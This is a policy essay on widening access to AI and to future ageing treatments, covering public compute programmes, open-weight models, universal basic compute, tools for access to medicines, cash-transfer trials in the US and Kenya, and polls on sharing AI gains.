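Most public projects so far supply computing power, the scarce part of AI. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and teachers access to computing time, data, models and training. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). NSF has now awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre.

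The award covers management and coordination but not research or equipment, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NSF says the computing comes from federal centres, universities and more than 25 private partners. The private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). California Compute, a group that campaigns for public computing, puts the resource's capacity at about 5,000 H100 chips. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 350 times as many at the end of 2025.

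California has a more ambitious plan but has achieved less. A 2025 state law calls for CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud platform with its own expert staff, preferably at the University of California. But the provision, which CounselStack reproduces, takes effect only when the legislature provides money, and the state's 2026 budget included none. An independent group then organised the planning consortium itself, with the responsible agency's approval, and expects to report by 1 January, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). In November the agency recommended funding CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to outside safety checkers. It wants independent researchers to be able to test advanced models on the state's computers. So far California has achieved more as a customer, by negotiating half-price access to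 Anthropic's Claude for state agencies.

The European Union is offering €10 billion towards seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Only about €1 billion of this was committed when bidding opened (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

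Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). At about $2 billion a day, they would very quickly match the public budgets.

| Project | Public money | Who is meant to use it | Time in which the four companies spend as much |
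|---|---|---|---|
| US research resource, operations centre | $35 million over five years | Researchers and teachers | 25 minutes |
| Empire AI, New York | $400 million, partly private | Universities | 5 hours |
| UK AI Research Resource | £300 million | Researchers | 5 hours |
| EU gigafactories | €10 billion on offer | Companies and researchers | 6 days |
| CalCompute | Nothing yet | Universities, nonprofits and community groups | – |

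The comparison is a little unfair to the public projects, because the companies spend most of this money on serving customers, and a university team studying how models fail may need only a few chips. But none of these centres could train a model to rival the best private ones.

Public centres also fall behind quickly if the state funds them only once. At the 30 per cent yearly loss of value that Trammell and Patel cite for AI chips, $400 million of hardware is worth about $67 million after five years. Keeping its value constant would cost $120 million a year. Governments are not very reliable at sustaining this kind of spending. FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) reports that NSF's budget was $8.75 billion in 2026, and that for 2027 President Trump requested $4 billion while a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion. Unlike a company, which can plan a data centre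 around its expected sales, a public laboratory may not know whether its funder will exist in the same form next year.

Whoever runs a public centre also decides who may use it. A researcher studying her government's use of AI might not want that government to control her computing time. An independent board could allocate the time instead, but governments can interfere with boards too. FABBS mentions the recent removal of the National Science Board, which oversees NSF and whose members normally serve six-year terms. Several centres under different authorities would probably be safer, because an applicant rejected by one could try another.

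### Publicly built models and open weights

Anyone can run a published AI model without a government's permission. Switzerland's Apertus is the best-known published model from public institutions. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built it and published its training data and code as well as its parameters. Anyone can use it commercially. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents, and a newspaper in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to CSCS (2026).

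EPFL's *Apertus* reports that the supercomputing centre devoted more than 10 million chip hours to Apertus and related models. At a rental price of 3 dollars an hour, that would cost about 30 million dollars, or a little over 3 dollars for each Swiss resident. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have supplied as many chip hours in under six hours. Apertus is less capable than frontier models as a result, and Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A public model can give a canton a translator that no foreign company can switch off, but a firm that has to defend itself against the newest hacking tools will want a stronger model.

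Running Apertus still costs money. Its larger 2025 version has 70 billion parameters, which need about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision, more than a single H100 chip can hold. The developers have since released 16 compact versions for people with weaker computers. The supercomputing centre runs the full model for Swiss academics. A separate project offers it to everyone and allocated over 115,000 chip hours to do so, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). That equals 160 chips running for a month, so the service would have to ration use if it became popular.

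Private companies supply much stronger open-weight models. Unlike the seller of a cheap subscription, a developer that has released a model's weights can't later raise the price, withdraw the model or decide that a customer no longer qualifies. Many hosting companies can offer the same model, so competition keeps its price down. Because the best open-weight models have lately trailed the best closed ones by only about four months, they also limit how long a leading company can charge a premium.

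But open weights protect access only to models a developer has already published. Companies release them for their own reasons, such as attracting cloud customers, and may stop when those reasons no longer apply. A government that wanted a dependable supply would have to pay for it. In one American attempt, the National Science Foundation is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million towards open models for science, which the Allen Institute for AI will develop.

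The main objection to open weights is that criminals can download them too. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had published, on one chip for less than $200. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse and ban the customer, but nobody can recall a model whose weights have been published. OpenAI wants governments to prepare "containment playbooks" for dangerous models of this kind, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. Such plans could help people defend themselves against copies already downloaded.

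Supporters of open weights reply that rivals soon match any capability, so secrecy only delays access. That is a reasonable argument when defenders need only a few months to prepare. For example, the developer of a model that is good at finding software flaws can give it to defenders first and publish it after they have fixed the worst ones. The argument is poor for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing a program. A government could sensibly fund open models for most purposes but allow only supervised access to those that would help someone make a pathogen. Poorer users would then need approval for a small part of what AI can do.

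### A share of computing power for everyone

In a 2024 podcast interview, Sam Altman wondered whether the future might have "universal basic compute" instead of universal basic income. Each person would get a share of a scarce resource, the computing power behind a future OpenAI model, and could use it, sell it or donate it to something like cancer research.

An equal share of today's computing power would be small. At the end of 2025, the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents and 8.2 billion people, or one chip for every 410 people. An equal split would have given each person three and a half minutes of chip time a day, worth about 64 dollars a year at 3 dollars an hour. That assumes the scheme takes every chip in the world. If it took a tenth of them, each share would be worth about 6 dollars a year.

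The amount would grow as companies built more data centres, but only if people owned a percentage of the total. A fixed allowance of tokens would soon be almost worthless. If prices kept falling by a factor of 13 each year, tokens that cost $100 today would cost about 60 cents in two years.

The effect of Altman's scheme also depends on whether people can sell their shares. If they can, most poor people would probably sell to companies that need more computing power, and the scheme would become a cash payment that rises and falls with the price of compute. That might still be worth having, especially if hardware owners end up with most of the income from AI. If people can't sell, someone who needs food would get three and a half minutes of AI instead, and much of the capacity might go unused. Selling one month's allowance would do less lasting damage than selling the right to all future ones,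 because the person would get another the next month.

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, which also proposed a public wealth fund, has a more conventional plan that includes a "Right to AI". OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises this right as affordable, widespread access to AI, with training. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wants free or low-cost options and compares the right to literacy campaigns and to bringing electricity and the internet to remote places. People starting a business would get small grants and shared infrastructure. AI-equipped laboratories would go to community colleges and hospitals as well as elite universities.

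OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), a paper for G20 ministers, suggests compute credits for new businesses and access to AI agents through libraries, schools and job centres. It warns that society "will ration intelligence" if the capacity to run AI stays scarce or expensive. OpenAI has also asked the US government to set aside a share of advanced AI for university researchers.

Governments would pay for most of these ideas. OpenAI is contributing $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits, to 14 outside projects to develop them, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Two of the projects examine the Right to AI and will report in 2027.

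In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that governments would subsidise both access to OpenAI's products and the energy supply behind them. He also points out that OpenAI lobbied against a 2024 California bill that would have created CalCompute. He allows that the company may have objected to other parts of the bill or to any state regulation of AI. But OpenAI stands to gain more from credits for its models than from a public competitor.

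Suppose a government gives 10 million households an AI credit of 100 dollars each, and the AI company spends 30 dollars per household on running the model. Of the 1 billion dollars in public money, 700 million goes towards the company's other costs and its profits. If chips are scarce, the extra demand may also raise prices for everyone who doesn't get the credit. The state could pay much less by asking companies to bid for the whole contract, much as the Global Fund does with HIV drugs. Companies that host open-weight models could bid too, but the state would still be paying for Nvidia's chips whichever company won.

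California's public colleges are buying commercial AI and also planning to build their own. In November the University of California announced another deal to give students ChatGPT. The state's community colleges have asked for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, which they say would cost a fraction of commercial products (KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers*). That is roughly $10 for each of their approximately 2 million students. Even if they don't get the money, a credible plan to build their own system may help them bargain with OpenAI.

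Access alone may not narrow the gap between users much. OpenAI found that among its paying business customers, companies in the top tenth for AI use produced 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical companies in June 2026, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI attributes much of the gap to training, tools and how companies organise their work, so a library that offers free AI may also need to teach people to use it.

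### Four ways to widen access to medicines

Governments and charities have more experience with medicines than with AI. They have used patent pools, compulsory licences, advance purchase commitments and prizes, which solve different problems.

A patent pool gathers licences from several patent owners and offers them to manufacturers together. Pooling is especially useful for HIV, because one pill may combine drugs from different companies. The Medicines Patent Pool, which began in 2010, obtained a licence for the HIV drug dolutegravir in 2014, within a year of the drug's approval in the United States. Indian manufacturers combined it with two older drugs in the cheap one-pill treatment that donors now buy for poor countries. But patent owners join voluntarily and usually exclude the countries where they expect to earn the most.

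A government can issue a compulsory licence when a patent owner won't agree to license an invention. World trade rules permit this if the owner gets some payment. In 2012 India let a local manufacturer, Natco, copy Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar for a 6 per cent royalty. The price fell by 97 per cent, from about 280,000 rupees a month to 8,800. Few governments use this power often, partly because they fear retaliation. The United States put Thailand on a trade watch list in 2007 after Thailand issued several such licences.

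Patent pools and compulsory licences make an existing drug cheaper. In an advance purchase commitment, donors promise to buy a product at a set price if it works, which can encourage companies to finish developing it or build a factory for it. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which kills many young children. Companies had to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and received a bonus on the early doses. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, which had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The first vaccines were already close to completion in 2009, so this is stronger evidence that a commitment can get a product to poor people than that it can get one invented.

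A prize lets a funder pay for a result without choosing the method. In 2014 a British foundation offered £8 million for a quick test that would help doctors avoid unnecessary antibiotics. A Swedish company won ten years later with a test that can identify a suitable antibiotic for a urinary infection within 45 minutes. The test is not free, because the company still sells it. Some economists would go further and give a drug's inventor a large payment in place of a patent, so that any manufacturer could make the drug at once. No country has replaced drug patents in general with such a system.

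### What would suit a treatment for ageing

The choice depends on what the treatment turns out to be. If it is an old drug such as metformin, proof that it works is still missing. That proof is a public good, because any doctor can use a trial's results without having helped pay for the trial.

A prize could reward proof that an unpatented drug extends life, but the long wait for results would make it very expensive. Suppose a trial costs 500 million dollars and has a one-in-five chance of success, and investors want a return of 10 per cent a year. To attract them, the prize must be about 4 billion dollars if the result takes five years, and about 27 billion if it takes 25. In the 25-year case, the state's expected cost would be about 2.6 billion dollars in today's money, assuming it discounts future spending at 3 per cent a year and pays only if the trial succeeds. Paying for the trial directly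 would cost 500 million. A government should therefore fund the trial of an unpatented drug itself, unless researchers find a reliable early sign of longer life, like the molecules in the mouse study.

One existing prize, XPRIZE Healthspan, avoids the wait by rewarding improved function rather than survival. It offers $101 million for a treatment that, in a year or less, restores at least ten years' worth of muscle, brain and immune function in older people. XPRIZE plans to announce the winner in 2030. Such a treatment could be valuable even if it didn't lengthen life, but an insurer still wouldn't know whether it did.

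If the treatment is a new, patented pill, an advance purchase commitment looks more suitable. The payment could rise with the evidence, for example $50 per patient a year if the drug improves health and $200 if it also reduces deaths. In exchange, the company would license generic manufacturers through a patent pool. The terms should include middle-income countries from the start, since licences for HIV drugs have often left them out. A compulsory licence would be a useful threat if the company refused, because pills are easy to copy.

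The threat would be weaker for a gene therapy, since a patent doesn't contain everything a manufacturer needs to know. Moderna announced in 2020 that it would not enforce its COVID vaccine patents during the pandemic. Scientists in South Africa still had to work out how to make the vaccine without the company's help, and had produced only laboratory quantities by early 2022. Before a whole-body reprogramming treatment could reach many people, its owner would have to share cell lines and production methods, and someone would have to build factories and train staff. A government is most likely to get the owner's help if it makes this a condition of funding the research, when the company still needs the money.

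## Trials and polls: what cash payments do and what the public wants

A government could give people money to buy what they need instead of paying for AI and medicine directly. Researchers have tested cash payments in randomised trials, which choose recipients by lottery and compare them with people who were not chosen. The trials show fairly clearly how monthly payments affect work. Their results on health differ sharply between rich and poor countries.

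### A thousand dollars a month in Texas and Illinois

The closest American test of an AI dividend is the OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study, which Sam Altman helped to fund. From November 2020 to October 2023, two nonprofits gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in and around Dallas and Chicago or in nearby rural counties. Their household income averaged about $29,900, and the $1,000 payment raised it by 40 per cent, according to Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*.

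Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely than the control group to be in the labour market, and they worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by 28 cents. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and there was no clear increase in new businesses or degrees.

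The recovery from the pandemic affected employment far more than the payments did. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that the share of people with a job rose from 58 to 72 per cent among recipients and from 59 to 74 per cent in the control group during the programme.

Recipients spent nearly all the money as it arrived. This matters for the proposals to spread ownership, because an AI dividend spent on food and rent would raise people's standard of living but leave the capital with its present owners.

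### More medical care, but no better health

Before the payments began, 29 per cent of participants had no health insurance and 27 per cent had skipped care they needed because of the cost. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Income Affect Health?* that recipients spent about $20 a month more on medical care than the control group and used hospitals, emergency departments and dentists more. But they did not report better access to care, and they had no more vaccinations or cancer screenings.

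Their physical health did not improve either, as measured by their own reports and by blood tests. The results rule out an average gain of more than 0.02 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 51st percentile. Stress and food security improved a lot in the first year, but these gains had disappeared by the end of the programme. The health of recipients' children did not change.

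Experts the researchers surveyed had expected larger effects on health and access to care. The trial provides little evidence about deaths, because few people aged 21 to 40 die in any three-year period. Its estimate is compatible with no effect or with a reduction of up to 79 per cent.

An equal payment is also a poor way to cover unequal medical bills. Suppose one person in 100 needs a treatment that costs $84,000, the American launch price of the hepatitis C cure. If the state gives everyone $840, the patient is still more than $83,000 short, while the other 99 receive money they don't need for the treatment. Spending the same total on insurance for everyone would pay for the patient's treatment. Even three years of OpenResearch payments, $36,000 in all, would have covered less than half the price.

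Miller and colleagues conclude that health insurance, cheaper prescription drugs or help with seeing a doctor would probably do more than cash to narrow the health gap. The Medicaid study described earlier linked insurance to fewer deaths among low-income adults, which supports this. Cash may still improve people's lives more overall, because they can spend it on whatever they need most.

### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

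The longest trial of a universal payment is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly began paying about 23,000 adults in 2018. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups (*Universal Basic Income*, 2023). In the villages that received money, every resident adult got it, rich or poor.

| | Long-term income | Short-term income | Lump sum | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
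| Villages | 44 | 80 | 71 | 100 |
| Payment per adult | $22.50 a month for 12 years | $22.50 a month for 2 years | About $500 in two instalments | None |
| Local businesses after about 2 years | Large gains | Smaller gains | Gains at least as large as with long-term income | – |
| Total work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | – |
| Household health spending | No clear change | No clear change | Rose | – |
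| Depression | Fell | Fell | Fell by less | – |

By the time of the survey, all three groups had received about the same amount of money. Villages with a long-term income had 25 per cent more non-farm businesses than the control villages, and those businesses' earnings, before counting the family's own labour, had nearly doubled. People did less paid farm work and more work for themselves. The promise of ten more years of payments seems to have mattered, since people with the short-term income started fewer businesses with about the same money. Many in the long-term group pooled their savings with neighbours so that they could take turns making a large purchase.

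Only the lump sum clearly raised health spending. One possible reason is that medical bills are often large and sudden, while a small monthly payment is easily spent on food. If so, a monthly AI dividend would do much more to help people afford a cheap daily pill than an expensive gene therapy.

During the pandemic, recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses but reported somewhat less hunger, sickness and depression than the control group, according to *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020). The researchers plan further surveys at seven and 12 years, according to GiveDirectly's *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* (2023). Those should show whether the long-term income, which will eventually cost about six times as much as the lump sum, achieves correspondingly more.

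### Where cash has saved lives

A separate GiveDirectly programme gave one-off payments of $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor Kenyan households. Walker, Shankar and colleagues collected records of over 100,000 births in the area and found that the money reduced deaths before the age of one by 48 per cent, from roughly 40 per 1,000 births to 21 (*Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, 2025).

Hospital births rose by 45 per cent, but medical care explained only part of the fall in infant deaths. Deaths also fell in places far from hospitals, where there was little sign that families used more care. Women in late pregnancy or with a newborn worked 24 fewer hours a week, and mothers were healthier and better fed. The benefit soon disappeared if the money arrived more than three months before or after the birth. A permanent income would always arrive in time, but each payment would be much smaller.

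The money also seems to have had lasting effects on living standards. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that, in early results from the same programme, recipients were still spending about 12 per cent more than similar households up to seven years later. GiveDirectly has an interest in this result, and the full study is still to come.

In *Money for Nothing*, the sociologist Dalton Conley (2026) tries to explain why money improved health in some places but not others. He points to Brazil, which raised its payments to extremely poor families in 2012. A comparison of families before and after the change found that deaths fell by 14 per cent and hospital admissions by 8 per cent, while spending on medicines rose by about half. These families had been too poor to buy basic medicines or enough food. Poor Americans in the OpenResearch trial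 mostly had some access to both, through food assistance and emergency care.

Conley also mentions Baby's First Years, an American trial that gave low-income mothers $333 a month and found no improvement in their health or their children's. The length of a study may matter too, since the Brazilian benefits built up over eight years, and three years of extra income may be too short to undo the damage of a poor childhood. But the simplest reading of all these results is that cash improves health most when people are dying for lack of cheap things, and a new treatment for ageing is unlikely to be cheap at first.

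### What no trial can test

OpenResearch's 1,000 recipients were spread across 19 counties, so they were too few to affect local rents or wages. A payment to every American adult might affect both. It would also cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's output, which the government would have to raise in taxes. Donors fund the trials, so the trials measure the effects of receiving the payment but not the effects of the tax.

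An equal payment to everyone also leaves recipients in the same order by income. Someone who gets $1,000 a month when her neighbours don't can outbid them for a flat or a place at a clinic. If they all get it and the number of flats and places stays the same, much of the money may go into higher prices. But a universal payment raises local spending and can create jobs, which may be why total work didn't fall in the Kenyan villages or in Alaska.

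No trial is permanent either. People who know that a payment will stop in three years have a good reason to keep their jobs, so the OpenResearch result may understate how many would leave work if the payments were permanent. The Kenyan payments last twelve years, which is much closer to permanent, but someone who is 25 when they start will be only 37 when they end.

An economy with little paid work is the hardest condition for a trial to reproduce. In every trial, employers still needed workers, and most participants used the money to supplement wages. After full automation, the payment might be people's only income. Growiec and colleagues argue that a basic income would then have to be funded by taxes on capital and rise with capital's income to keep inequality down. Nobody has tested how people would live on a payment that rose and fell with the profits of AI companies, or whether those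 companies' owners would let it continue.

Conley expects the comparison to change as well. Today's trials compare people who have a job and cash with people who have only a job. If AI caused mass unemployment, a trial would have to compare cash with involuntary idleness, which seriously harms health. In that case, the Brazilian results might be a better guide for Americans than the OpenResearch ones, since many more people could not afford food and medicine. But money alone might not replace the companionship and sense of purpose that people get from work.

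The AI Dividend, a small American programme, began in March 2026 to pay $1,000 a month for a year to 25 to 50 workers who say they have lost work to AI. BIEN (2026), an international network of people who study and promote basic income, objects to calling this a basic income. The organisers' initial $300,000 would cover 25 people. The payments could help those people a great deal, but 25 is far too few to detect effects as small as those in the OpenResearch trial.

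### Polls on sharing the gains from AI

Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to own half of each large AI company is more popular than its prospects in Congress suggest. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 American adults on the day he introduced the bill and the day after. Respondents said whether they supported a bill to make AI companies hand over half of their shares to a fund owned by the American public. A random half of them read that the proposal came from Sanders, and the rest read that it came from "a Senator".

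Support was 69 per cent without Sanders's name and 64 per cent with it. With groups of this size, the five-point gap could be due to chance. The name seems to have mattered more to Republicans, whose support was 59 per cent without it and 48 per cent with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). News reports such as The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies* attribute the 69 per cent to all 1,690 respondents, but it comes only from the 849 who didn't see the name.

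The answer options probably mattered more than the name. People could support or oppose the plan, strongly or somewhat, but could not say they were unsure. Three other questions in the survey offered that option, and between 33 and 56 per cent of people chose it. If a third had done so here and the rest had split in the same proportions, support would have been 46 per cent, still about twice the opposition but not a majority.

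The question also left out the costs, such as halving the stakes of existing shareholders, including pension funds. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a survey that tried to address this by showing people arguments for and against each policy. It covered 79 ideas, including taxes on AI, a sovereign wealth fund and wage insurance. CSAIP, which develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, ranks the ideas by relative popularity. It warns that some policies big enough for the problem will be hard to sell to the public.

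Most of the support for Sanders's plan seems to rest on what people expect AI to do, rather than on losses they have already had. In the Verasight survey, 72 per cent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 25 per cent thought AI companies had made their personal finances worse. Support could therefore grow or shrink as people find out what AI does to their jobs.

In polls, support for a basic income depends heavily on who would pay for it. In late 2017, Gallup and Northeastern University asked Americans about a universal basic income to help people who lost their jobs to AI, and 48 per cent supported it. Among those supporters, 80 per cent wanted companies that benefit from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, but only 46 per cent would pay higher taxes themselves. About 22 per cent of all respondents therefore both supported the payment and would help fund it. In 2020, the Pew Research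 Center asked about paying every adult citizen $1,000 a month, whether or not they worked, without mentioning AI, and 45 per cent were in favour.

Economists' answers depend on the funding too. In 2016 the University of Chicago's IGM Forum asked a panel of leading American economists about paying every citizen over 21 a basic income of $13,000 a year. The money would come from abolishing all other transfer programmes, including Social Security (the public pension) and Medicare (public health insurance for older people). Hardly any thought this would be better than the existing system. But an economist could reject that exchange and still support a basic income that was funded by taxes on AI profits and left Medicare in place.

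### Polls on living to 120

Pew's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) is still one of the most detailed surveys of what Americans think about life extension. In March and April 2013, Pew asked 2,012 adults about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Of these, 38 per cent said they would want the treatment themselves and 56 per cent said they would not, but 68 per cent thought most other people would want it.

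Some of Pew's respondents may have imagined 40 extra years of frailty. *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner et al., 2016) asked 1,000 Americans how long they would like to live if guaranteed mental and physical health. More than seven in ten chose 120 years or longer. The promise of health probably explains much of the difference between the two surveys, though perhaps not all of it, because the samples also differed in other ways. Demand for a treatment that kept people healthy could therefore be much higher than Pew's figure suggests, which would make unequal access more contentious.

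Pew also found that two thirds of Americans expected only wealthy people to be able to get the treatment, while 79 per cent said that everyone who wanted it should be able to. At least 45 per cent must have held both views, and so expected an outcome they thought was wrong. As with the Sanders poll, respondents could endorse access for everyone without accepting a trade-off, because the question gave no price and did not say who would pay.
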